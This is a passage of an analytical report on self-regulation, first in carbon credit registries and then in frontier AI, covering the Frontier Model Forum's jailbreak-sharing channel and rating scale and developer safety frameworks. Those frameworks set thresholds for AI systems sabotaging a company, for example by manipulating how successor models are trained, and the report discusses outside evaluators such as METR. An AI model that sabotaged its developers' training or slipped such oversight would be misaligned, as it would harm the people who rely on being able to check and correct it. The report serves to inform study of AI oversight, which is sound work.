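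Inflated baselines were the main cause. The Peruvian projects' baselines predicted an average loss of 3,661 hectares a year, while the projects prevented an estimated 686 hectares. West and colleagues suggest that developers may have relied on alarming past trends, and that the rules then kept each baseline fixed for ten years. Some developers may also have inflated their baselines on purpose.

Verra reasonably objects that control areas can miss local threats. If a developer picks a forest because a new road is about to reach it, a control area with the same history but no road would lose less forest than the project area would have lost without protection. The comparison would then understate what the project saved.

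To address a version of this problem, the researchers compared forests that already had projects with forests where projects started later. Developers had chosen both groups, so both probably faced similar threats. They found no significant effect in this comparison either, though with so few sites they could have missed a moderate one. They also acknowledge that a good control area may not always exist and that their data may leave out some causes of deforestation.

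In the Cambridge study that Verra preferred, Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues matched individual pixels on satellite maps instead of whole areas. They found that forests with projects lost about 0.2% of their area a year, compared with 0.4% for matched forest elsewhere. *Effectiveness of Carbon Pricing and Compensation Instruments* (2025), a review of earlier research, gives the average reduction as 47%. But it also reports that projects in the Brazilian Amazon issued about three times more credits than their real reductions supported.

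*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) calculated what share of credits each group's results would justify. The share was 42% for the Cambridge group and 8.2% for West's group, including an earlier study of Brazil. But the two groups had studied partly different projects, and for the 26 they had in common the shares were much closer, at 18.5% and 10.5%. Even by the method Verra preferred, these 26 projects received more than five credits for every tonne of emissions they avoided.

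The two groups agree less on which projects did best. The correlation between their estimates is only 0.4, so the estimates are better evidence about Verra's forest credits in general than about any single project.

Both groups also left out other possible errors. Probst and colleagues cite a study of 12 Verra projects whose developers had estimated the carbon in each hectare at 23% to 30% above the values in scientific literature. Another study, of 57 Verra forestry projects, found that developers had underestimated the risk of later losses such as fires. On average, they received 26.5% more credits than they would have if they had properly allowed for that risk.

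### A review of almost a billion credits

Probst and colleagues combined these forest results with studies of other project types. Their sample covers 2,346 projects and 972 million credits, about a fifth of all credits issued. They estimate that about 812 million of the credits in the sample do not represent real reductions and the other 16% or so do.

| Project type | Real share of credits | Programme |
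|---|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, an industrial gas | 68% | UN |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% | Verra |
| Destroying SF6, another industrial gas | 16% | UN |
| Cookstoves | 11% | Gold Standard, Verra and UN |
| Wind power in China | 0% | UN |
| Improved management of US forests | 0% | California's offset rules |

Only two of the six rows include projects from either registry, so the 16% can't be used to rate Verra or Gold Standard. The zeros are also a little strict, because Probst and colleagues entered 0% wherever a study found no statistically significant effect, and studies can miss small real effects. The review doesn't independently confirm the studies it combines, since West and the main cookstove study's lead author helped write it.

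The table's figures look unfavourable to Gold Standard, but they are not quite comparable. Gold Standard banned avoided deforestation projects, where a quarter of the credits were real, and certified most of the cookstove projects, where 11% were. However, the cookstove figure includes corrections to nearly every step in the calculation, while the forest figure mainly corrects the baseline. The forest figure would be lower if it also allowed for overestimated carbon.

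### Cookstoves: the same product under different rules

Both registries certify cookstove projects, so these offer the best chance to compare their rules within one project type. *Pervasive over-crediting from cookstove offset methodologies* (Gill-Wiehl, Kammen and Haya, 2024) examined 51 projects in 25 countries, which account for 40% of the credits issued under the five methods it studied. It recalculated each project's credits without site visits, replacing doubtful numbers in the project's own calculation with values from published research. The projects had generated 26.7 million credits but avoided only about 2.9 million tonnes of emissions, or 9.2 credits for every tonne avoided.

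Some of the excess came from assumptions about how much people used their new stoves. Developers' surveys found that 86% of the stoves were in use and that their owners cooked 98% of meals on them. Independent research on similar projects found 58% and 52%. If 1,000 households receive stoves, the developers' figures are equivalent to about 840 households cooking every meal on them, and the independent figures to about 300. Developers hire the surveyors, and households tend to give the answers they think the surveyors want.

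The largest error was in estimating how much of the wood a project saved would not have grown back. A project should earn credits only for that share, because trees that grow back take the carbon from the burned wood out of the air again. Developers' estimates of the share were on average three times as high as the researchers'. Better estimates had been public for eight years, but every project in the sample used a higher one.

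None of these errors is enormous alone, but they multiply, so three errors of 1.5 times each produce more than three credits for every real tonne. The researchers also made corrections in the developers' favour. For example, the UN's methods calculate emissions as if families would otherwise have burned fossil fuels, which gives projects too few credits.

The results differ greatly by method. TPDDTEC is Gold Standard's general-purpose method. The two methods whose names begin with AMS come from the UN's Clean Development Mechanism.

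| Method and new fuel or stove | Written by | Credits per real tonne | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metered, biomass pellets | Gold Standard | 1.5 | 0.6–2.4 |
| AMS-I.E, ethanol | UN | 5.4 | 3.2–7.6 |
| TPDDTEC, bottled gas | Gold Standard | 5.9 | 0–16.3 |
| TPDDTEC, charcoal | Gold Standard | 8.6 | 4.5–12.8 |
| TPDDTEC, firewood | Gold Standard | 8.9 | 0–26.9 |
| Simplified, firewood | Gold Standard | 19.8 | 2.5–37.2 |
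| AMS-II.G, charcoal | UN | 21.0 | 12.7–29.4 |
| AMS-II.G, firewood | UN | 23.5 | 0–49.3 |

Under the metered method, a project uses meters or sales records to track every household's fuel use. TPDDTEC requires staff to weigh the fuel in a sample of kitchens over several days. This is less reliable, partly because people may use the new stove more while someone is watching. The simplified method and AMS-II.G rely on short surveys and laboratory tests of the stoves. In the standard AMS-II.G survey, households report whether they used their new stove in the last week or month. A "yes" counts as constant use for the next year or two, with a deduction if the household also reports using its old stove.

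The metered method's good result rests on only three projects, none of which had received credits when the researchers chose them. The result also depends on the fuel. A company can count the pellets it sells, but many families gather firewood for free, so Gold Standard could not have fixed its firewood projects simply by making them all use the metered method.

These errors can produce a larger share of excess credits than Verra found in its cookstove fraud case. After C-Quest's falsified surveys came to light, Verra judged that 32% of the credits were excess. If a project receives 9.2 credits per real tonne, 89% of its credits are excess, even without falsified data.

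Probst and colleagues describe a similar result from India, where researchers randomly gave efficient stoves to 96 of 187 households as part of a UN-approved project. The households with new stoves did not use significantly less wood than the others, and 40% of them also kept cooking on their old stoves.

Gill-Wiehl and colleagues want carbon money to go only to stoves that meet the World Health Organization's definition of clean, which rules out nearly all wood-burning ones. *Excluding poorest is not the answer to over-crediting in the cookstoves sector*, a reply by Roth, Masera and colleagues, who work on cookstoves, welcomes a critical look at the carbon programmes but argues against leaving out the poorest households. Concern for those households is a good reason to keep funding better wood stoves, but it does not justify counting emission cuts that the stoves did not achieve.

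### Different projects or stricter rules?

Gold Standard's credits could be better than Verra's because it certifies different projects, or because it applies stricter rules to the same ones. The difference in projects explains the biggest scandal, since only Verra certified avoided deforestation and so only Verra could have issued millions of bad credits for it. Excluding those projects was a real success for Gold Standard's eligibility rules, but it isn't evidence of how well Gold Standard counts carbon in the projects it accepts.

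The firewood results come closest to testing the second explanation. On the central estimates, the UN's method, AMS-II.G, produced 2.6 times as many credits per real tonne as Gold Standard's method, TPDDTEC. But this does not compare Verra's credits with Gold Standard's, because both registries let projects use UN methods and the study does not separate their projects. The confidence intervals also overlap widely, so the true difference between the methods could be much smaller or larger.

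Gold Standard also accepted the UN's cookstove method, AMS-II.G, and its own simplified method was nearly as inaccurate. Although it had written better rules than the UN's, it let developers choose these weaker ones. Verra made the same mistake when it left the correction to its forest method, VM0015, optional.

The evidence supports a modest claim for Gold Standard, the registry founded by NGOs. It avoided the most notorious type of project and wrote the best cookstove method. But nobody has shown that its cookstove credits were better overall than Verra's, and even under its main firewood method, projects received almost nine credits for each tonne of emissions they actually avoided. Gold Standard also let drinking-water projects claim too much, though it later retired credits to compensate.

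### The Integrity Council's decisions

Since 2024 an outside body has judged both registries by the same criteria. The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM), an independent non-profit, first decides whether a registry is sound and then assesses its methods one by one. Credits from an approved method can carry the council's quality label. Both Verra and Gold Standard passed the first stage, but many of their methods failed the second:

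| Project type | Gold Standard | Verra |
|---|---|---|
| Cookstoves | Metered method and TPDDTEC approved; simplified method and AMS-II.G refused | New method approved; older one withdrawn before a decision |
| Household biogas | Own method approved; two UN methods refused | One UN method refused |
| Renewable power | UN methods refused | Same UN methods refused; own newer method approved |
| Landfill gas | UN methods approved | Same UN methods approved, and later its own version |
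| Rice farming | Approved | Approved |
| Avoided deforestation | Not certified | New methods approved; older ones not submitted |

Many of the approvals have conditions. The two registries usually get the same result for UN methods because they use the same text. A UN method counts as part of a registry's own rules once the registry adopts it (ICVCM, 2025).

In March 2026 ICVCM listed 22 refusals, 12 for Gold Standard and 10 for Verra. Eighteen of these were for nine UN methods that the council refused for both registries. Gold Standard's other three refusals were for household energy, and Verra's other one was for an industrial gas.

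This count makes Verra look better than it should. Verra withdrew its older cookstove method and never submitted its older methods for avoided deforestation, under which it had issued more than 400 million credits. Gold Standard let the council judge its simplified cookstove method, and the council rejected it.

The cookstove decisions largely agree with the research. According to ICVCM's *Integrity Council approves three cookstove methodologies among latest decisions*, the rejected methods were not rigorous enough about how much fuel people burned or whether they kept using their stoves. The approved methods must use better estimates of how much wood regrows. Projects in the market had assumed, on average, that 86% of the wood would not regrow, and the council expects its conditions to bring that figure below 50% in most cases. If nothing else changed, a fall from 86% to 50% would cut the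 carbon dioxide savings a project can claim by about 40%.

Carbon Market Watch's *ICVCM hits on promising recipe for cookstoves methodologies* (2025) praised the refusals and called Gold Standard's metered method one of the most robust available. But the NGO argued that the council was too lenient with both TPDDTEC and Verra's new cookstove method, because the conditions it imposed do not address every source of over-crediting. That seems right for TPDDTEC at least, since errors in reported stove use can remain even when the estimate for wood is sound.

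Verra has since won approval for more methods. In *Integrity Council announces new batch of assessment decisions*, ICVCM conditionally approved Verra's newer renewable energy method. Credits already issued under that method do not qualify, according to Eco-Business' *ICVCM approves another carbon credit standard, mangrove restoration rules as high integrity*. In August 2026, Verra (2026) announced that its methods for rice and landfill gas had been approved.

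By July 2026 the council had approved 41 methods and refused 25, and about 115 million credits qualified for its label, according to ICVCM's *Integrity Council announces CCP-Eligible program decisions*. Most approvals are for new versions of methods that have issued very few credits, as ICVCM noted earlier in the year. The approvals show that the written rules have improved, but they are not evidence of the quality of most credits companies have already bought.

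Verra had not issued any credits under its new forest method, VM0048, when the council approved it in November 2024. In *The ICVCM endorsement of project REDD* (2024), the ratings agency Calyx Global judged it a vast improvement on older methods that had allowed "extreme over-crediting", but warned of remaining risks. The method's jurisdiction-wide baselines are close to what West and colleagues had recommended. But projects cannot use it without official maps of deforestation risk. Fastmarkets' *Verra delays crucial VM0048 baselines* reported that the maps for Peru, Colombia, Guatemala and the Democratic Republic of Congo would not appear before the second half of 2025.

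## The Frontier Model Forum: an association of AI developers

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has a narrower job than the forest and carbon bodies. It publishes safety guidance for frontier AI developers and gives its members a private channel for sharing information about threats, but it does not certify companies or their models.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the FMF on 26 July 2023. The founders gave it four aims: to advance safety research, identify good practice, share knowledge with governments and others, and support uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer (Anthropic, 2023). The FMF has since dropped the last aim and concentrates on severe risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

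In October 2023 the companies chose Chris Meserole, who had run an AI policy programme at the Brookings Institution, as executive director. Amazon and Meta joined later. According to the Forum, to join they had to show that they were building or deploying frontier models and had a record of including safety measures when developing them.

### What the legal form permits

The FMF is a 501(c)(6) organization, the US tax code's category for business leagues, which are exempt from income tax. ProPublica's *Economic Forum*, an entry on another business league, gives the purpose of such bodies as "the improvement of business conditions" and notes that donations to them are not tax deductible. A business league can charge membership fees, promote its members' common interests and lobby for them.

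The FMF says its purpose is to provide public benefits, and it has a policy against lobbying. Its legal form doesn't prove that it puts industry first, but it doesn't require the FMF to serve anyone outside the industry either.

Lobbying can also be hard to distinguish from giving information. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), delivered to a US House subcommittee, Meserole said he would not advocate specific policy measures. He then urged policymakers to build on existing information-sharing channels rather than create new ones, and to provide clear guidance on antitrust law. The FMF runs one of those channels, so his advice, even if good, favoured the FMF and its members.

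### Who can join

Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* sets out three criteria for companies:

- Capability: the company must have the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale.

- Safety record: the company must publicly acknowledge the risks of frontier AI and publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing them. It must also show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a model's release, and that it supports outside research, including third-party evaluations.

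- Contribution: the company must take part in the FMF's activities and support it financially for at least three years.

The founders originally asked only for a "strong commitment" to safety. The newer wording is better because it requires a public document that outsiders can compare with a company's behaviour. By February 2026 every member had published a safety framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

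Under the capability criterion, a frontier model is one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A company can therefore qualify even if its best model is slightly less than a year behind the leaders'. NGOs, universities and unions cannot qualify, however much they know about AI safety, whereas the same kinds of organisation hold most of the votes in the FSC.

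Membership is voluntary, and the FMF still had only six members in June 2026. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, identifies Elon Musk's xAI as the one major frontier developer that is not a member.

### A board of company representatives

Each voting member appoints one director, according to the FMF's first tax return, which Siviq reproduces. Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* gives the directors' job titles:

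| Member | Director's job |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
| Anthropic | Head of Global Affairs |
| Google | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs, Google DeepMind |
| Meta | Director, AI Policy and Governance |
| Microsoft | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer |
| OpenAI | Head of National Security Policy |

Four of the six have jobs in policy or public affairs, and none of the six has safety research in their title. Technical staff and some outside experts on biological risks contribute through working groups instead.

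On its tax return for the year to June 2024, the FMF counted four of its five voting directors as independent. The tax form treats directors as independent if, roughly, they receive no pay from the organisation and do no significant business with it, so a full-time employee of a member company can qualify. Such an employee would not be independent under ISO's definition.

The FMF also had a conflict-of-interest policy that required some people to disclose financial interests and family ties. The board's main conflict is that its directors work for the companies that the FMF's guidance covers. Disclosure does little about this because it is already public. The FMF had no whistleblower policy that year.

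### The missing advisory board

The founders promised to set up an advisory board "over the coming months", with people from a range of backgrounds, to help guide the FMF's strategy. The FMF's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* repeated the promise. In September 2024, the FMF's *Our mission* still described the board in the future tense and said that its members would include people from academia and civil society.

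By September 2026 the FMF had removed its mention of the advisory board from the same page, and the annual report doesn't mention one. There is no public sign that the board advised on anything, and it apparently never came into being.

Outsiders have a weaker position in the FMF than in Gold Standard, where NGOs lost their formal power but kept the right to comment on projects and propose rule changes. The FMF consults outside experts, and in February 2025 it held a public discussion of safety frameworks alongside the AI summit in Paris. But it chooses whom to invite, and nobody outside the member companies has a right to see a draft or object to it. An advisory board could not have blocked decisions, but its members could have resigned in protest.

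### Guidance and research grants

The FMF publishes short issue briefs and longer technical reports on subjects such as how to test models for dangerous capabilities, when to add safeguards and how to use third-party assessors. Companies can ignore this guidance, though some of it may be adopted into formal standards. Meserole told Congress that the FMF contributes to standards work, and he cited a project at INCITS, a US standards committee, to standardise safety frameworks.

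A March 2025 brief proposes that developers publish some results of tests for biological risks, share others only with trusted experts, and keep the rest private. Some secrecy makes sense, because detailed results could help someone plan an attack. But the brief reflects the thinking of the member companies, which also have a commercial reason to keep embarrassing results private.

The FMF also runs the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme of research grants. This is four times the FMF's operating revenue of $3 million in its 2025 financial year. The fund's money came from the four founding companies, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn.

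At first the Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, managed the fund. A committee of independent experts, company experts and people with experience in grantmaking was to support its work. In its first round, the fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients. One grantee, SecureBio, developed a 322-question test of how well AI models can help with practical problems in virus research. AI companies, regulators and academic researchers can all use the test.

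Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the FMF took over. In November 2025 it awarded more than $5.2 million to another 11 recipients. The member companies now oversee a fund that pays for tests of their own models, which may give them a reason to favour tests their models will pass. The annual report contains no sign that they have done so, but it names no outside committee that now helps choose the projects.

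### Sharing threats in confidence

In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists:

- flaws in models, including jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards

- threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model

- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as the ability to help with biological weapons

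If OpenAI's security staff find a jailbreak that probably works on other companies' models, they can send the details to the Forum's other members. Those members can then test their own models and strengthen the safeguards. They may use the details only for safety and security, for example to improve their tests or plan for incidents.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that its members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, safety protocols and information about security flaws, and that this had helped them make their models safer. It did not report how many warnings members had shared or describe any repairs, so outsiders cannot test the claim.

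Members have also used the channel against competitors. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies were sharing information through the FMF to detect "adversarial distillation", in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one without permission. Meserole argues that distillation copies a model's capabilities but not its safeguards. That is a real safety concern, but the companies would want to stop the copying anyway for commercial reasons.

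The founders wanted governments and other groups to take part in information sharing. By May 2026 only the six members were using the channel, although the FMF planned to include other frontier developers and was exploring ways to share information with governments.

### How the FMF wrote a rating scale

The FMF's most recent rule-making concerns cyber jailbreaks, which unlock a model's ability to help with hacking. Companies had no common way to rate how serious a jailbreak was, so two teams could judge the same one differently, or a team could spend time on a minor one while a dangerous one remained unfixed.

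Anthropic was the first member to act, publishing a draft scale in early July 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). It had worked on the scale with partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for using AI in cyber defence, and had received feedback from the government.

The FMF released version 1.0 of its own scale in November. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) likens it to CVSS, a widely used scoring system for software flaws. The FMF's scale and Anthropic's use almost the same four factors: how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of task it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* does not credit Anthropic's draft, but the resemblance suggests the draft was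 at least an important source.

FMF staff and security experts from the member companies put the scale together. Executives from every member except Meta praised it in the announcement.

Anyone can email comments on the draft until 21 December 2026. The FMF will then review them "in consultation with our members" and use those it considers relevant. It has not promised to publish the comments or explain rejections. It also has not announced an outside review of the draft, whereas Verra requires one for its methodologies.

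The scale rates failures of the companies' own safeguards, so they would benefit from a lenient one that makes these failures look minor. Anthropic's draft partly guards against this by allowing assessors to raise a jailbreak's calculated rating but not lower it. The FMF plans to check whether different assessors reach similar ratings and whether the ratings reflect real differences in risk. If it publishes the results, outsiders will have some evidence of whether the scale works.

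The FMF offers the scale as a way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first. It has not announced any deadline for fixing the serious ones or any duty to disclose them.

### No audits or sanctions

Forest and carbon schemes need someone to set standards, audit companies, accredit auditors and punish breaches. The FMF does only part of the first job, by writing guidance. Neither its membership criteria nor its annual report mentions a power to fine, suspend or expel a member, and there is no known case of the FMF doing so.

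A company must provide evidence of its safety record to join the FMF, but the FMF has published no procedure for rechecking that record. If a member released a model in violation of its own safety policy, the other five members could complain privately, and the FMF could issue more guidance.

Expulsion would be a weak threat even if the FMF had a procedure for it. Unlike the FSC, the FMF has no label that buyers insist on, so an expelled AI company would probably keep its customers. Expulsion could also make the company's models less safe, because it would no longer receive other members' warnings about new threats.

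Lawfare argues that the FMF lacks the legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight of a true self-regulatory organisation. Three of the FMF's founders are now planning a separate self-regulatory body, SAFA.

### Does the FMF need to be closed?

The FMF's lack of power may help with its main practical task, which is getting companies to share information about risks. A company that finds a serious flaw in its model has little reason to tell its competitors if they can then punish it. The FMF's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that sharing becomes less useful if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. Publishing the details of a new jailbreak would also help attackers.

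For these reasons the FMF wants to separate voluntary sharing from compulsory reports to governments. Companies would report serious incidents to the authorities and discuss near misses among themselves. This is sensible if someone other than the companies decides what counts as serious. The FMF wants precise definitions of reportable incidents, with input from the companies that would have to report them. Precise definitions would make reports easier to compare, but narrow ones could let companies avoid reporting embarrassing events.

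Antitrust law gives the members another reason for caution. It restricts agreements between competitors, so companies that discuss unreleased models could be suspected of coordinating their business plans. The FMF says its legal arrangements keep the exchange within the law, but Meserole has asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law might also prevent developers from jointly pausing their work, a possibility that Anthropic had raised.

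These are good reasons to keep the details of an attack secret and to involve lawyers in the exchange, but they do not explain why the FMF has no outside directors or advisory board. Outsiders could help oversee its guidance and grants without seeing confidential warnings. The FMF could also publish how many flaws its members shared each year and how quickly they fixed them, without describing the flaws.

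Lawfare also argues that competition pushes each developer to sacrifice some safety, and that this will continue until they can coordinate without breaking antitrust law. Clearer antitrust rules might let the FMF's members agree on stricter limits. But an exemption broad enough for binding agreements could also help them shut out competitors, so lawmakers would have good reason to demand outside oversight in return.

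## Developer safety frameworks: rules that companies write for themselves

The FMF publishes advice on safety frameworks, which are sets of conditional promises, but leaves each company to write its own. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year.

### From dangerous ability to safeguard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for example, sets a threshold for models that could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic tests its models for this ability. For models that have it, the company promises to use filters to screen for dangerous content, reward outsiders who find ways around the filters, and protect the models against theft. A higher threshold covers models that could replace the rare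 experts needed to design a new weapon.

Anthropic's other two thresholds concern AI systems that work inside companies or governments. One covers systems with enough access to commit serious sabotage, for example by manipulating how a company trains their successors. The other covers systems that automate AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if AI progress has doubled in speed, or soon will, and automation is a plausible cause.

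Doubling means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. A year at double speed would therefore bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) rather than an 18-fold one (9 × 2). In July 2026 Anthropic added that the threshold isn't met if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down by as much.

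OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria, including plausibility, measurability and severity.

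OpenAI also tracked persuasion until 2025, when it dropped the category and stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). OpenAI said persuasion did not meet its criteria. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was unconvinced, and argued in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI still had a responsibility to act, even if society also had to respond. But because OpenAI wrote both the criteria and the list of categories, nobody else could make it keep persuasion on the list.

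Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, credits the company with extending its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend) and models used only inside the company.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
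| Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Safety Framework |
| Main dangers | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, who can overrule an internal Safety Advisory Group | Unclear whether any body could stop a release against executives' wishes |

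At Anthropic, staff draft a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the company's safety framework, decide whether the risks are acceptable. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group with no financial stake in Anthropic that helps choose its directors. A report needs approval from the board and the Trust only if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI poses similar risks anyway.

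The same two officers propose amendments to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic issued five new versions between February and July 2026. By contrast, the FSC, where three chambers must agree, took 11 years to replace its rule on intact forests.

### Who does the checking

By ISO's definitions, these are first-party assessments. The company writes the thresholds, runs the tests, judges the results and can change the thresholds afterwards.

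A company that writes its own rules can relax them when it falls short, as Anthropic's early experience shows. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses that it reported in October 2024. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and it responded by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six. Some other tests had not established the safety margin that the policy called for, so Anthropic replaced the fixed margin with a more general requirement. The lapses were minor, and Anthropic disclosed them itself. But if a forest manager broke a rule, a certification body would normally make the manager comply rather than relax the rule.

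Anthropic also assesses its own progress on safety research. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding weaknesses in its weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its rewards programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it built an automated system, compared the system's findings with the participants', and met the goal in October, almost three months early. Anthropic chose the goal and the comparison and judged the result itself, though the system may well be that good.

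Outsiders take part in these frameworks by invitation. OpenAI commissions outside tests, which it describes as a supplement to those under its own framework. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, would have access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff received workspace and company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

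Anthropic must arrange an outside review of a Risk Report if the Trust requests one, or if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information that readers need to judge the risk. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust did not request a review of the August 2026 report, but METR reviewed part of it anyway. Anthropic also promises a roughly annual outside check of whether it followed its own procedures, though not of whether its conclusions were right.

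METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from models in use in July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold.

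Anthropic could remove confidential information from METR's work before publication. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could disclose that the evidence was missing, but readers mostly have to trust METR that the evidence supports its conclusions.

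Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the people it evaluates and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, but its public criticism of Anthropic suggests that these ties have not silenced it. The objection about authority is harder to answer, since Anthropic could legally have ignored both of METR's reviews.

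A second-party assessment would need someone with a user's interest, such as a hospital that could test a model before buying access to it. But hospitals would probably check for wrong diagnoses and leaks of patient data rather than whether the model could help someone make a bioweapon, because the victims of a bioweapon could be anywhere.

In a third-party assessment, someone other than the company would have to control the work. Evaluators would need access that the company could not withdraw, and someone neutral would have to settle disputes over what to publish. Anthropic suggests in its own policy that third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. It suggests that standards bodies and auditors could do this under voluntary arrangements in the meantime, which is close to what SAFA's founders plan.

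### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer commits Anthropic to do this regardless of what its competitors do.

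Anthropic's main reason was that the total risk from AI depends on many companies. If one careful developer stops while the others continue, it argued, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do whatever other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic (2026) also said the new version would make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

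The company still promises to delay its work in two situations, both involving models past the automated-research threshold:

- Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.

- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has made a strong case for its safety. Anthropic must then match their precautions.

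Neither promise applies if even one careless competitor is close behind, when commercial pressure to cut corners is likely to be greatest. Anthropic also judges for itself whether the evidence is clear enough, although it acknowledges that it will often lack the information to be sure.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers accused the industry of moving the goalposts and urged Anthropic to reverse the change. They noted that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned similar pledges. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its organisers cited the February decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners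 sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*.

Anthropic's argument reasonably describes the incentives, which are those of a prisoner's dilemma, but it is weaker as a justification for the change. An unconditional promise gives competitors some assurance that at least one company won't overtake them if they slow down. If every company makes its promise depend on the others, each can wait for someone else to move first. The change is also suspicious under the definition of capture used for the other standard-setters, because the company covered by the rule loosened it and outsiders objected.

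Anthropic soon said it had met the new policy's automated-research threshold, in a stock-market filing of 10 November quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The filing came five days after METR published its doubts, though an earlier version had already warned that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold.

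Under the original policy, Anthropic would have had to pause if it met such a threshold without adequate safeguards. The current policy commits it in that case to security research, closer monitoring of its own AI development and other measures, but not necessarily to a pause.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had nevertheless suspended the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers it infeasible and undesirable to stop AI development, but argues that companies need to slow down at this stage.

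The pause counts in Anthropic's favour because it shows the company will give up some business for safety even when no rule requires it to. But the pause covers general release, while much of the danger from automated research arises inside the company. The pause is also voluntary, so Anthropic can end it whenever it chooses.

### OpenAI holds back a model

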